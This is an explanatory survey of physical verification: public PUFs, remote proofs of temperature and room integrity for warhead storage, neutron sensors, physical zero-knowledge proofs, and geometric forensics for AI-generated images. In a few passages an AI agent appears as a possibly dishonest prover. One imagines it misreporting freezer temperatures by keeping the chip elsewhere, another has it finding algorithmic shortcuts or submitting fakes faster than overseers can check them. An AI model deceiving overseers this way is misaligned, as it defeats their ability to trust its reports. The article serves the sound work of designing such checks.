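The maker can work out the values of *a* from recorded challenges and responses. With 10,000 lasers and 10,000 sensors, a simulation needs about 100 million additions, whereas the light forms its pattern in nanoseconds. Rührmair's group successfully predicted a prototype's responses, but they had not designed the prototype for speed, so the difference in speed is an estimate.

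Counting additions may also overstate the gap. The sums for different sensors are independent, and a machine that adds numbers in pairs can total 10,000 of them in 14 rounds. Doing this for every sensor at once would take a lot of hardware, about 50 million adders in the first round, but AI chips are built to do this kind of calculation, multiplying a table of numbers by a list. Rührmair acknowledged that some of the work could run in parallel but still expected a detectable gap.

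His group also proposed two electrical designs. One uses memory cells that fail to store a new value when the supply voltage is too low. The voltage changes rapidly during a long series of reads and writes, so a simulator has to do extra work to determine which writes failed. Each step depends on the last, so the simulator can't divide up the series. Rührmair expected the gap in speed to be small but enough to defeat attackers on a limited budget. He left open whether a custom chip could close it.

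The other design is a grid of analog cells that all exchange signals at once. In earlier research, such grids were up to 1,000 times faster than digital computers at certain tasks, such as recognising images. The grids may be too complex for cheap products.

*Time-bounded authentication* applies a similar idea to field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The verifier can use a record of the chip's individual timing to check a response, but only the genuine chip can produce the response before the deadline.

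*Practical Public PUF Enabled by Solving Max-Flow Problem on Chip* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2016) criticised several earlier designs. Beckmann and Potkonjak's circuit generates brief voltage pulses, whose number in theory grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. Li and colleagues objected that pulses this short tend to die out, so the gap between running the circuit and simulating it would be much smaller in practice. The designers of another public PUF had argued that simulating it required multiplying large matrices, but parallel computers can do that quickly. Li and colleagues also thought that the optical version would need a nonlinear material to be secure, which they considered an open problem.

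Their own design is based on the maximum-flow problem, which is to find the most water that can flow from one point to another through a network of pipes with different capacities. On the chip, electric current takes the place of water, and the links between nodes have limits that vary because of random differences in manufacturing. When the voltage is high enough, the current settles at the maximum without any calculation. The chip contains two networks of the same design, and its response is a single bit showing which one carries more current.

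For *n* nodes, the settling time grows at most in proportion to *n*, while the running time of the best known algorithms grows at least in proportion to *n*². Checking a proposed flow is much easier than finding one, so the verifier can ask the prover for details of the flow and avoid most of the slow calculation.

Li and colleagues simulated circuits of up to 100 nodes and extrapolated from the results, but did not build the chip. They estimated that a 900-node chip would respond in about a microsecond and that an ordinary workstation would take about a second longer. A chip with 190 nodes would be enough for the same gap if it used a feedback loop with as many steps as the chip had nodes.

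Those estimates depend on timings of widely used programs, because no software was available for the best known algorithms. Dividing the one-second gap for 190 nodes by 190 steps gives about 5 milliseconds per response. Comparing this with the full second for 900 nodes shows that the simulation time grew roughly as *n*³·⁴, much faster than *n*². If a better program also took 5 milliseconds at 190 nodes but its time grew only as *n*², the gap at 900 nodes would be about 0.12 seconds.

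In the feedback loop, one wrong response makes all the later challenges wrong. In the simulations, large changes in temperature and voltage altered 8.5% of a 100-node chip's responses on average. If every response had an independent 8.5% chance of being wrong, a loop of 100 steps would finish without a mistake about once in 7,500 tries. The device would have to correct errors at every step, and the time this takes would count against the deadline. Rührmair's analysis assumes the designer has already made the responses stable.

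### How the speed gap ages

Simulators get faster over time, while the object's speed is fixed when it is made. If the object starts out *c* times as fast as the best simulator, its lead lasts for log₂ *c* doublings in simulator speed. If simulator speed doubled every two years, for example, a factor of 2 would last two years, a factor of 1,000 about 20 years, and a factor of a million about 40. A verifier can replace the object before its lead runs out. Rührmair's definition allows for this by limiting how long the attacker may have had the description.

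A faker can also speed up the simulation by using more computers. A feedback loop forces the simulator to take the steps in order, but many processors can still share the work within each step, as they could with the optical design.

Better algorithms are harder to plan for, since a single discovery could eliminate the gap without the verifier noticing. Li and colleagues call their gap rigorous, but they base the simulation time on the best known algorithms, and nobody has proved that a parallel computer cannot do better. They did include approximate methods in their comparison, which matters because a faker only has to determine which of two networks carries more current. They estimate that at 900 nodes the two currents differ by about 9% on average, so a rough calculation would often be enough.

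A faker might also train a machine-learning model to predict the responses. Training can take months if the finished model produces responses before the deadline, and Rührmair requires that no such model be feasible. This requirement is hard to meet because the description is public, so an attacker can generate as many challenge-response pairs as time allows. Li and colleagues found that two standard learning methods made over ten times as many errors on their design as on an arbiter PUF. Their tests used no more than about 10,000 pairs, which an attacker could simulate in about a minute even for a 190-node chip.

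AI systems that discover algorithms make it more likely that someone will find a shortcut, and the prover may be one of them. For comparison, in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that an internal Claude model had found, though it does not break the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

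The damage from a later shortcut depends on what people used the object for. Beckmann and Potkonjak wanted to use public PUFs to exchange secret keys, which may have to stay secret for many years. An eavesdropper can find the key by simulating the same search that the holder performs on the device, so the holder's only advantage is that the device is faster than the simulation. Rührmair calculated that to keep an eavesdropper busy for 100 years, the holder would have to work for almost nine hours if the device were 100,000 times as fast, and for about five minutes even if it were 10 million times as fast. He doubted that practical, inexpensive devices could reach factors that large.

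Identification needs a much smaller gap, and the gap only has to exist at the time of the exchange, because a faster computer built later cannot meet a deadline that has already passed. But a saved list of challenges and correct answers is not proof by itself, since anyone could have calculated the answers after the exchange. An overseer who wants to rely on an old exchange therefore needs a trustworthy record of when each challenge went out and each answer arrived.

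## Checking a distant room or sensor by its physical response

*Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014) proposes a way to prove statements about the physical world over an ordinary digital connection, using physical unclonable functions. Designers of these objects usually try to stop heat and movement from changing their responses, but virtual proofs rely on such changes. If an object's responses depend on its temperature, a correct response is evidence of both its temperature and its identity. The prover's site holds no secret key, and the verifier does not have to trust any measuring equipment there.

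### Temperature, distance and destruction

Most of these protocols need a *witness object*, which the verifier makes, measures in private and then hands to the prover. The prover may open and study it.

Suppose an AI agent manages a distant vaccine freezer, and an overseer wants to check the temperatures it reports. The overseer takes a chip whose responses vary with temperature and records its responses to random challenges at each temperature of interest. The chip then goes into the freezer. When the agent reports −20 °C, the overseer sends some of the challenges recorded at −20 °C and accepts the report if the responses match. Each challenge works only once, so the overseer must record many of them. Covering 21 temperature levels, with 50 challenges per check and enough for 1,000 checks at each level, takes about a million recorded challenges and responses.

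The challenges must also have answers that depend on temperature. Earlier tests of one existing chip design found that 6% to 10% of responses did. Most users of that chip would discard the challenges that produce such responses, but a virtual proof would use only those challenges.

A correct set of answers shows that the chip was at −20 °C during the exchange, but the vaccines may not have been, because the agent could keep the chip in a different freezer. In Rührmair's analysis, the verifier can conclude where the chip is only if nothing except digital messages goes in or out of the prover's site.

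Listing every possible reading is harder for a camera than for a thermometer. A list of every possible image from a camera with just 100 black-or-white pixels would need more than 10³⁰ entries. Rührmair suggested proving each pixel's reading separately, so that the list would grow only in proportion to the number of pixels.

Two optical tokens can be used to prove the distance between them. A laser shines through both, producing a speckle pattern that changes if the gap changes by as little as about a wavelength of light. The method works for small gaps but not for distances of metres. Tokens can also be used to prove destruction. The verifier records the responses of one token, seals it inside another and records the responses of the combined object. The prover later answers challenges for the combined object, melts or dissolves the outer layer, and answers challenges for the inner token.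 Correct answers to all the challenges show that the prover removed the layer during the exchange. Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*, report successful proof-of-concept experiments for the optical and chip-based protocols.

Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions*, noticed that the temperature protocol has a weakness because a chip might respond almost identically at two of the listed temperatures. In their version, the device reads its temperature sensor and appends a code for that temperature range to the challenge, so that different ranges produce different responses. They tested eight programmable chips between −20 and 80 °C. Responses stayed the same 79% to 88% of the time as the temperature varied.

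This fix weakens the link to the real temperature, because the response now depends mainly on the code, which the device supplies, and much less on how warm the chip is. A dishonest prover who had the chip and entered a false code would often get the response the verifier expected. Chatterjee and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not have the chip, which may be reasonable for a sensor on an insecure network but not when the prover is the suspect.

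They also trained a model on 200,000 challenge-response pairs. It predicted each response bit with 76% to 79% accuracy, so it would get all four bits right up to 39% of the time. They considered this low, but their verifier accepts a report after a single matching response, so the model would succeed at that same rate.

### A radio fingerprint of a room

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a whole room into a physical unclonable function. They wanted to check that nuclear warheads stay in storage without sending inspectors back regularly. Non-deployed warheads make up about 70% of the world's stockpile, and satellites cannot see into the vaults that hold them.

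In their system, one antenna sends out radio waves, which bounce off the walls and contents of the room before reaching a second antenna. Some frequencies arrive more strongly than others, in a pattern that depends on the position of everything in the room. If the pattern never changed, an attacker could record and replay it, which the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer* compares to sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera. The researchers therefore added 20 aluminium mirrors, each on its own motor. The challenge is a list of 20 mirror positions, and the response is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz.

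They built a prototype in a steel container 6 m long, 2.2 m wide and 2.1 m high, which held empty 55-gallon steel drums. The antennas sat on opposite sides of a metal box, so the signal could not travel straight from one to the other.

In the setup phase, the verifier visits the site, installs the equipment, seals the room and enrols it by recording a secret list of random challenges and their responses. The proof phase is remote and follows the usual PUF procedure. The prover has a short deadline to set the mirrors, measure the response and send it back.

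The queries must be frequent enough that the prover cannot disturb the room and restore it between them. Tobisch and colleagues suggest an interval of perhaps a minute, while the Max Planck Society gives hourly queries as an example. One query a minute for a year would use 525,600 pairs, which the prototype would take about two and a half days to record at about 0.4 seconds per pair.

The verifier can make a shorter list last by mixing in decoy queries, which are random challenges that are not on the list. The verifier cannot check the answers to decoys, but the prover cannot tell which queries they are. Decoys lower the chance of catching a brief disturbance. If one query in 60 is real and the prover disturbs the room for ten queries, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of the ten is real. If the prover permanently removes something from the room, the next real query should reveal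 it.

The researchers measured the system's sensitivity by moving one drum in small steps and repeating the same 100 challenges at each step. A shift of about 1 mm moved the average change in the responses beyond the normal range of noise, whose upper limit they set at three standard deviations above the mean. A shift of about 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing the drum. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same challenge remained much more alike than responses to different challenges, but a treaty would require the room to stay that stable for years.

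The fingerprint can show that the room has not changed since the setup phase, but not what was in it then. Radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through steel, so the system cannot detect what is inside a closed drum. To swap the contents, though, the prover would have to enter between queries and put everything back to within about a millimetre. The fingerprint also does not show where the room is. Tobisch and colleagues suggest that the parties could prepare a special container and install it wherever the prover chooses. The prover could in principle move the container later if nothing inside it shifted.

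### How hard the room is to fake

Each of the 20 mirrors has 200 positions, which gives 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, possible challenges, but many of these produce almost the same response. The researchers turned one mirror at a time and found that it had to rotate by 44° before the verifier could reliably detect the change. Each mirror therefore has about eight effective positions, from which they calculated that the room has at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, effective challenges. Measuring all of those at 0.4 seconds each would take almost 15 billion years.

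The prover could instead try to simulate the room. An accurate simulation would divide the space into cells about a hundredth of a wavelength across, or about 750 billion cells at the highest frequency. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that the problem would have about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times as many as in the largest simulations of the day, and the prover would have only a few seconds to solve it. Nobody attempted the simulation to test this estimate. The prover would also need a precise map of the room and its materials, and the verifier could make mapping harder by adding crumpled foil or irregular metal foam.

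A learned model is a more serious threat because its predictions only have to be close enough to pass. The researchers collected more than 5 million challenge-response pairs using 4 to 20 mirrors, and trained four types of model on them. The best was a neural network, but with 16 to 20 mirrors and a million training pairs, it still could not produce responses that the verifier would accept.

The network's error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the training data reduced the error by about the same proportion. The largest training set had 1.28 million pairs. The researchers extrapolated from this trend to estimate that an attacker would need about 3 million pairs to break a system with 16 mirrors and about 11 million to break one with 20.

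They estimate that measuring 11 million pairs would take about eight weeks (56 days). At exactly 0.4 seconds per pair, it would take 51 days. The largest training set took up to seven days to collect, or nearly half a second per pair, and at that rate it would take about 60 days. The estimate is therefore consistent with the speed of the equipment.

Eight weeks is a short time for a system meant to guard a vault after a single visit, especially since the prover operates the equipment and can record pairs between queries. Adding mirrors would extend that time. The increase from 3 million pairs for 16 mirrors to 11 million for 20 suggests that the number of pairs grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of mirrors. If that continued, about 40 mirrors would withstand ten years of continuous measurement, but this estimate is based on two figures that are themselves extrapolations.

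The estimate also depends on how efficiently an attacker's software learns. Tobisch and colleagues assume that better neural networks would reduce the data needed by only a constant factor, in line with studies of machine learning in other fields. Even under that assumption, a tenfold improvement would cut the eight weeks to less than six days. The assumption may be too optimistic, because the models received only the mirror angles and had to learn from the data how the reflected waves combine, without the kind of conversion that helps attacks on arbiter PUFs.

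However, the researchers' definition of success favours the attacker. They counted the system as broken once the average prediction error fell below the verifier's threshold. A real attacker would have to pass many queries in a row, which requires smaller errors.

### A neutron detector made of unclonable gel

Before relying on a room's fingerprint, a verifier needs to know what the room contains. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a detector that could help by testing whether an object contains uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the key ingredients of nuclear weapons.

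An ordinary secure sensor takes a reading and then signs it, so someone could alter the reading before it is signed. In this detector, the material that senses the neutrons is also a physical unclonable function. A small glass vial holds a gel containing superheated droplets, each 0.1 mm wide, and much smaller solid spheres, with tens of millions of spheres per cubic centimetre. When a neutron with enough energy hits a droplet, the droplet can boil into a bubble about 0.6 mm wide. The bubble pushes nearby spheres aside and permanently changes the speckle pattern that a laser produces in the gel.

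An inspection would go as follows:

1. The inspector makes the detectors, records challenge-response pairs for each one in private, and brings them to the site.
2. The host X-rays them and takes apart a random selection to check that they contain nothing harmful.
3. The two sides place the object between a neutron source and the detectors. The source's neutrons have too little energy to make bubbles, but if they split uranium or plutonium atoms, some of the neutrons released have enough.
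4. They switch off the source and shuffle the detectors. A host who had put dummies beside the object and kept the real detectors elsewhere would then be caught out.
5. The inspector sends challenges, and the host measures the responses with its own laser and camera, which the inspector does not have to trust.

If the responses match the records, the detectors are the originals and no bubbles formed, so the object did not contain uranium-235 or plutonium-239. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because neutrons, tampering or rough handling could cause it. The detector is therefore best suited to proving that something is absent. Faking a pass is difficult for a dishonest host, although spoiling the test is easy.

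Philippe and d'Errico estimated that each detector has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ distinct challenges. Even at a billion measurements a second, recording all of them would take more than nine months, while an inspection would last days or weeks. They knew of no successful modelling attack on an optical PUF, but they said new techniques for seeing through scattering materials might be a starting point for one.

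The researchers exposed vials of the gel to a neutron generator. In the cloudier gels, between one and nine bubbles made the response completely unrelated to the original. About one in 4,400 of the generator's neutrons produced a bubble, so nine bubbles would take roughly 40,000 neutrons passing through the vial. A smaller dose might change the response only partly. The researchers did not carry out a full inspection with nuclear material, and they called for government experts to try to defeat the detector.

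### Confirming a property without revealing the object

Countries keep warhead designs secret, so an inspection must not reveal more than the parties have agreed. In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested adapting zero-knowledge proofs to this problem. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) was the first paper to define these proofs formally for physical objects. A *physical zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that an object has a certain property without revealing anything else about it.

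In one of their protocols, Alice has two closed bins, each holding fewer than 100 balls, and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. She prepares ten sets of four containers. For each set she picks a secret random number *r* from 0 to 99, puts *r* balls in each of two containers, and puts *r* + 100 in each of the other two. Bob chooses nine sets to open and checks that Alice filled them correctly.

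In the last set, Alice keeps the pair of containers that will bring the final count in each to between 100 and 199, and destroys the other pair. Bob decides at random which container goes with which bin. Alice pours the balls from each bin into its container, and Bob counts the total in each. If each bin held 30 balls and *r* is 85, Alice keeps the containers with 85 balls each, and Bob counts 115 in both. If *r* is 40, she keeps the containers with 140 each, and he counts 170 in both. Every total from 100 to 199 is equally likely whatever the bins held, so Bob cannot learn from the total how many balls were in them.

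To cheat, Alice has to rig the one set that Bob leaves closed, which she has a one in ten chance of doing, and also guess how he will match the containers to the bins. She succeeds at most 5% of the time, and preparing more sets would lower that rate.

In the warhead comparison, neutron detectors replace the containers. The host gives two matching detectors the same secret starting count, then exposes one to a trusted reference warhead and the other to the warhead under test. If the warheads are identical, the final counts should agree. Neutron counts vary by chance, so the parties would have to allow some difference.

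The proof of secrecy covers only the physical steps the parties have agreed on. Fisch and colleagues assume that neither side will cheat in a way the other would notice, such as breaking open a bin. They must also assume that the permitted steps leave no useful traces. In another of their examples, Alice uses litmus paper to show that a liquid is acidic without revealing how acidic it is. She has to destroy the paper afterward because Bob could analyse what remains on it.

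In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested equipment for comparing a warhead with a reference. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and a detector counts those that arrive in two short periods. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs the neutrons that would arrive in one period but not those in the other, so the ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases. The beam also passes through a uranium foil whose thickness the host keeps secret, meant to stop the inspector from working out the object's composition from the ratio. The electronics discard everything outside the two periods, use no software, and consist of about 500 simple components that people can examine individually.

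In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake warhead, gave 0.482. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty. The researchers excluded measurements taken while the neutron generator's output was unstable. The test objects were thin plates, and the researchers have not yet tried the equipment on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

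The host also needs to know that the inspector has not rigged the equipment to leak secrets. Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure in which the inspector supplies several copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. With ten copies, Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of undetected substitution at about 2%, which is the chance that two rigged copies are the two left intact. A single rigged copy would be left intact 20% of the time, and one might be enough to leak a secret.

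Secrecy can also weaken as measurements accumulate. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) studied a related method in which X-rays pass through an object to a single-pixel detector. Each measurement gives one number, which reveals very little about the object's shape, but from 1,030 simulated measurements with 1% noise they reconstructed spheres with up to three layers, based on simplified models of a warhead. They assumed that the object was symmetrical and its centre was known, and they left out the secret foil, so a real inspection would be harder to exploit. Still, the parties would be wise to agree on how many measurements the inspector may take and what each one may reveal.

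## Perspective, shadows and reflections in images and video

To check a room by radio, the verifier must first install equipment there, but an overseer often has only a photograph or video that somebody else took. A passive check can still test whether the picture fits the way light travels and cameras form images. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two such tests in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*. In both, the verifier draws lines on the picture and checks whether they meet at one point.

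### Lines that should meet

An ideal camera projects the scene through a single point. Put that point at the origin, with *X* running to the right, *Y* upward and *Z* straight ahead. A point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) then appears in the picture at

*x* = *fX*/*Z*, *y* = *fY*/*Z*,

where *f* is the focal length measured in pixels. Dividing by *Z* makes distant things look smaller.

If a straight rail starts at (*X*₀, *Y*₀, *Z*₀) and runs in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), its horizontal position in the picture after *t* steps is *f*(*X*₀ + *ta*)/(*Z*₀ + *tc*). As *t* grows, the horizontal position approaches *fa*/*c* and the vertical position approaches *fb*/*c*. These limits depend only on the rail's direction, so all rails with that direction converge on the same point in the picture, the *vanishing point*. The exception is *c* = 0, when the rails run parallel to the sensor and stay parallel in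 the picture.

A lamp, the tip of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one straight line, and a camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight. So if you draw a line on the photograph from each shadow point through the point that casts it, all the lines should meet at the image of the lamp, even if that is outside the frame. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so in sunlight the lines meet at a vanishing point. This is where the sun appears or, if the sun is behind the camera, where the camera's own shadow would fall.

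An object's reflection in a flat mirror appears directly behind the glass, as far behind it as the object is in front. The lines joining objects to their reflections are all perpendicular to the mirror, and therefore parallel, so in the picture they also converge on a vanishing point.

### Three posts under a lamp

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels stands 2 m above level ground. A lamp hangs 6 m above the ground, and three posts are each 3 m tall. In metres from the camera, the lamp is at (0, 4, 6) and the tops of the posts are at (1, 1, 5), (−2, 1, 8) and (2, 1, 6). Each post is half as high as the lamp, so its top is halfway between the lamp and the tip of its shadow. The shadows therefore end at (2, −2, 4), (−4, −2, 10) and (4, −2, 6).

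The projection formula gives these positions in the picture, measured in pixels from its centre:

| | Top of post | Tip of shadow | Line through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | (120, 120) | (300, −300) | *y* = 400 − (7/3)*x* |
| Post B | (−150, 75) | (−240, −120) | *y* = 400 + (13/6)*x* |
| Post C | (200, 100) | (400, −200) | *y* = 400 − (3/2)*x* |

All three lines pass through (0, 400), where the lamp appears. An examiner could find that point from the photograph alone, without knowing the focal length or any distance in the scene.

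Suppose a forger added post C and ended its shadow at (300, −200) instead. The shadow would still point away from the lamp and might look fine, but the line through it would be *y* = 700 − 3*x*, which misses the lamp by about 95 pixels. If the examiner marked both ends of the line 5 pixels off, the line would shift by only about 15 pixels at the lamp, so careless marking cannot explain the gap. The examiner needs at least three lines, because any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere.

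Farid explains that an examiner can more easily match a point on an object to the right point on its shadow if the object has a distinct feature, such as the corner of a cube. Lens distortion bends straight lines and may have to be corrected first. Small errors also matter more when lines are nearly parallel. If two lines cross at an angle of 2°, moving one sideways by one pixel moves the crossing by about 29 pixels.

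### From spliced photographs to generated ones

Farid's interest in physical tests goes back to the 2004 US presidential election. According to Longreads, which summarised a profile of him in *Science*, someone had combined two photographs to show the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. Farid reasoned that people photographed in different places would probably be lit differently. Geometric tests proved effective against such forgeries because people are poor at noticing wrong shadows and reflections, and because forgers struggle to match a three-dimensional scene using software that edits flat pictures.

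AI image generators learn from pictures and don't necessarily model the scene explicitly, so Farid expected them to make similar mistakes. In a talk described in PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'*, he examined a generated picture of four hostages. Lines that should have been parallel in the scene had no common vanishing point, and the shadows were inconsistent. The noise also didn't look like noise from a camera.

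*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a large scale. The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels of real photographs and of pictures from the generator Kandinsky. On indoor scenes it was right 97% of the time. They then took the pictures it had classified wrongly or with low confidence and gave them to three other classifiers that never saw the pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third a map of the estimated perspective at each point.

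Sarkar and colleagues used the measurement-tampering benchmark's ranking score, which is 0.5 for guessing. On indoor scenes where the pixel classifier was unsure, it scored 0.51, while the classifier that saw only straight lines scored 0.82. On outdoor scenes, the perspective map did best, with 0.84. The three tests also complemented one another. About 54% of the hard indoor pictures from another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, failed all three, and only 2% passed all three.

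These classifiers learned whatever separated the two groups, which may not always have been a perspective error. Heat maps of the areas that influenced their decisions often highlighted visible errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights. The classifiers also worked on pictures from generators they had not trained on, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which supports the idea that they detected geometric errors. But they failed on pictures from DeepFloyd, although a classifier trained on DeepFloyd pictures could detect them. Either DeepFloyd made different mistakes or the classifiers had partly learned features specific to Kandinsky.

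Sarkar and colleagues suspected that generators would need a new structure, not just more training data, to get the geometry right. The paper's full title ends with "for now", which suggests they thought the failure might be temporary.

### How the generators of 2026 do

*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) measures the geometry of video with a benchmark called PDI-Bench. One of its three tests uses the projection formula directly. A rigid object of height *H* at distance *Z* appears *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, so *h* multiplied by *Z* should stay constant as the object moves. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bus 3 m tall appears 100 pixels tall at 30 m and 200 pixels at 15 m, and the product is 3,000 both times. If a generated bus is only 150 pixels tall at 15 m, the product has fallen to 2,250, so the bus has shrunk by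 a quarter. The benchmark records the change in the logarithm of the product, which here is about 0.29.

The other two tests check whether the object moves smoothly through space and whether the distances between points on it stay in proportion. Software estimates depth and camera movement from the video. The overall score is weighted 40% scale, 40% motion and 20% rigidity, and a lower score is better. Wu and colleagues also report MathPass, the share of clips that pass the mathematical checks.

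| Source of clips | Overall score | Scale error | MathPass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.12 | 0.07 | 86.7% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 89.3% |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 85.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 67.9% |
| Sora | 0.83 | 1.68 | 70.4% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.88 | 1.85 | 57.1% |

In spring 2026, every generator's clips were worse on average than real video. Seven computer vision experts who rated a sample of the clips by eye put the sources in the same order.

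Scores varied widely around these averages. HunyuanVideo scored 0.10 when an object moved straight toward or away from the camera, close to the 0.07 of real video, but 2.41 when something briefly hid the object. In a separate trial, Wu and colleagues ran a small video model to 129 frames, past the 81 it had trained on. Objects still moved smoothly, but their sizes drifted badly, with a scale error of 2.86. An examiner therefore has more to find in long clips and in clips where objects are briefly hidden.

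For a single clip, the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. A Seedance clip one standard deviation better than the model's average would score 0.11, better than the average real clip. A faker can also make many clips and choose which one to send. There were only 15 real clips, and the scores include errors from the depth-estimation software. Wu and colleagues add that their tests assume rigid objects, so they suit a bus better than a person or smoke.

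A similar benchmark, *Illusion or Integrity?* (2026), tests whether one camera movement can explain how the whole background shifts from frame to frame. If the camera only turns, a single formula predicts where each background point goes. If it also travels, each point has to stay on a predictable line. The benchmark counts a background as consistent if at least 97% of the matched points fit and the typical error among them is no more than 3.5 pixels, so a small part of the background can move wrongly and still pass.

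### The missile over Minab

In March 2026, journalists asked Farid about a seven-second video of a missile strike in Minab, in southern Iran, where an attack on 28 February had killed more than 150 people at a girls' school. By then he had reviewed dozens of convincing AI-generated videos of bombings and other disasters. Saslow writes in *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes* that Farid was nearly certain this one was fake too when he first watched it.

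Farid's measurements, however, suggested that the video was real. The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) reports that he plotted the missile's path and found it straight, which he said would be hard to fake because the camera was moving between frames. A forger would have had to place the missile differently in each frame to offset the camera's movement. A second expert, Siwei Lyu, found no signs of AI generation.

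Other checks compared the video with the world outside it. The *Washington Post* matched a clinic's gate and a small tower to satellite pictures. PolitiFact describes how Bellingcat, an investigative group, used the shadows to estimate the time of day and compared it with the time of the strikes. This check may expose a fake whose shadows agree with one another but don't match where the sun should be. But the sun follows almost the same path on consecutive days, so shadows can't distinguish a video shot at noon today from one shot at noon yesterday.

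The video was apparently genuine, but any claim that it showed the strike on the school was false. Smoke was already rising from the direction of the school when the clip began, and the missile it showed probably struck the military compound next door.

Analysis of this kind is slow. *Fake?* (UCLA Faculty Association, 2026) quotes a newspaper profile in which Farid was still confident that he could solve almost any case, but said that on social media "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". An overseer usually has longer than that, but an AI agent can submit photographs much faster than an expert can draw lines on them, so overseers would like to automate the work.

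### Highlights and the Fresnel law

Kumari, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *Light2Lie*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, look at how surfaces reflect light. The Fresnel law describes how much light a smooth surface reflects at different angles. A common approximation is

*F* = *F*₀ + (1 − *F*₀)(1 − cos *θ*)⁵,

where *F*₀ is the fraction reflected when light arrives head-on and *θ* is the angle between the light and the perpendicular to the surface. For glass, *F*₀ is about 0.04. The formula then gives 4% head-on, 7% at 60° and 41% at 80°, which is why a shop window looks like a mirror from the side.

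Real surfaces are rough, so computer graphics treats them as fields of microscopic mirrors. The brightness of a highlight is then roughly

*s* = *DGF*/(*N*·*V*).

*D* measures how many of the tiny mirrors tilt the right way to send light to the camera, *G* accounts for mirrors that block one another, and *N*·*V* is the cosine of the angle between the camera's direction and the perpendicular to the surface. Light2Lie calculates *s* across a picture and feeds the result to a neural network along with ordinary visual features.

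The software has to guess these quantities because a photograph does not show them directly. It estimates the relief of the surface from texture and contrast, then uses that relief, not the actual lighting, to derive the directions of the light and the camera. For *F*₀, Kumari and colleagues trained a network to output 0.04 for every real picture and 0.96 for every generated one, on the grounds that generated surfaces look smoother and shinier. The output is therefore a classification of pictures as real or generated, not a measurement of *F*₀. For example, a real photograph of a silver spoon would have a target of 0.04, although polished silver reflects most of the light that hits it.

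When the training and test pictures came from the same generator, the system caught 92% to 99% of generated pictures and passed 91% to 99% of real ones. It did much worse on pictures from DreamStudio, a commercial service, when it had not trained on them. On art, it caught 75% of the fakes but also flagged 51% of the real pictures. On news photographs, it caught only 20% of the fakes, which the researchers attribute to compression and professional editing. Averaged over five kinds of picture, with real and fake counted equally, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 74% seems to be the share of fake art it caught.

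Some of the paper's other figures also need care. It reports an F1 score of 69% on the news pictures. This score combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of the pictures it flags that are fake, so a detector that catches 20% of fakes cannot score more than 33%. When the researchers slightly changed the pixels to fool the system, it still flagged every fake, but the reported scores imply that over 40% of the pictures it flagged were real.

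Kumari and colleagues argue that the system relies on physics because the physical features alone were 98.1% accurate on generated faces, compared with 89.9% for the visual features alone. But *F*₀ alone did exactly as well as the full reflection score, so the rest of the formula added nothing measurable. The system can recognise pictures from generators it has seen, most of which were several years old, but the results do not show that those pictures break the Fresnel law.

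### Physical laws or editing traces

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these two possibilities. It has 500 simple 3D-rendered scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders in a room. Each scene has one correct picture and ten that break a physical rule, for a total of 5,500 pictures. For example, a shadow points the wrong way, an object floats, a mirror shows the wrong object, or a distant object covers a nearer one.

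The benchmark includes the same violation made in more than one way. For example, the researchers can give an object a wrong shadow by moving the light or by copying in a shadow from another rendering. The results look alike, but the methods may leave different traces, such as a faint halo where the software joined two pictures. A model that has learned the rule about shadows should recognise both violations, but one that has learned to look for halos will fail when there are none.

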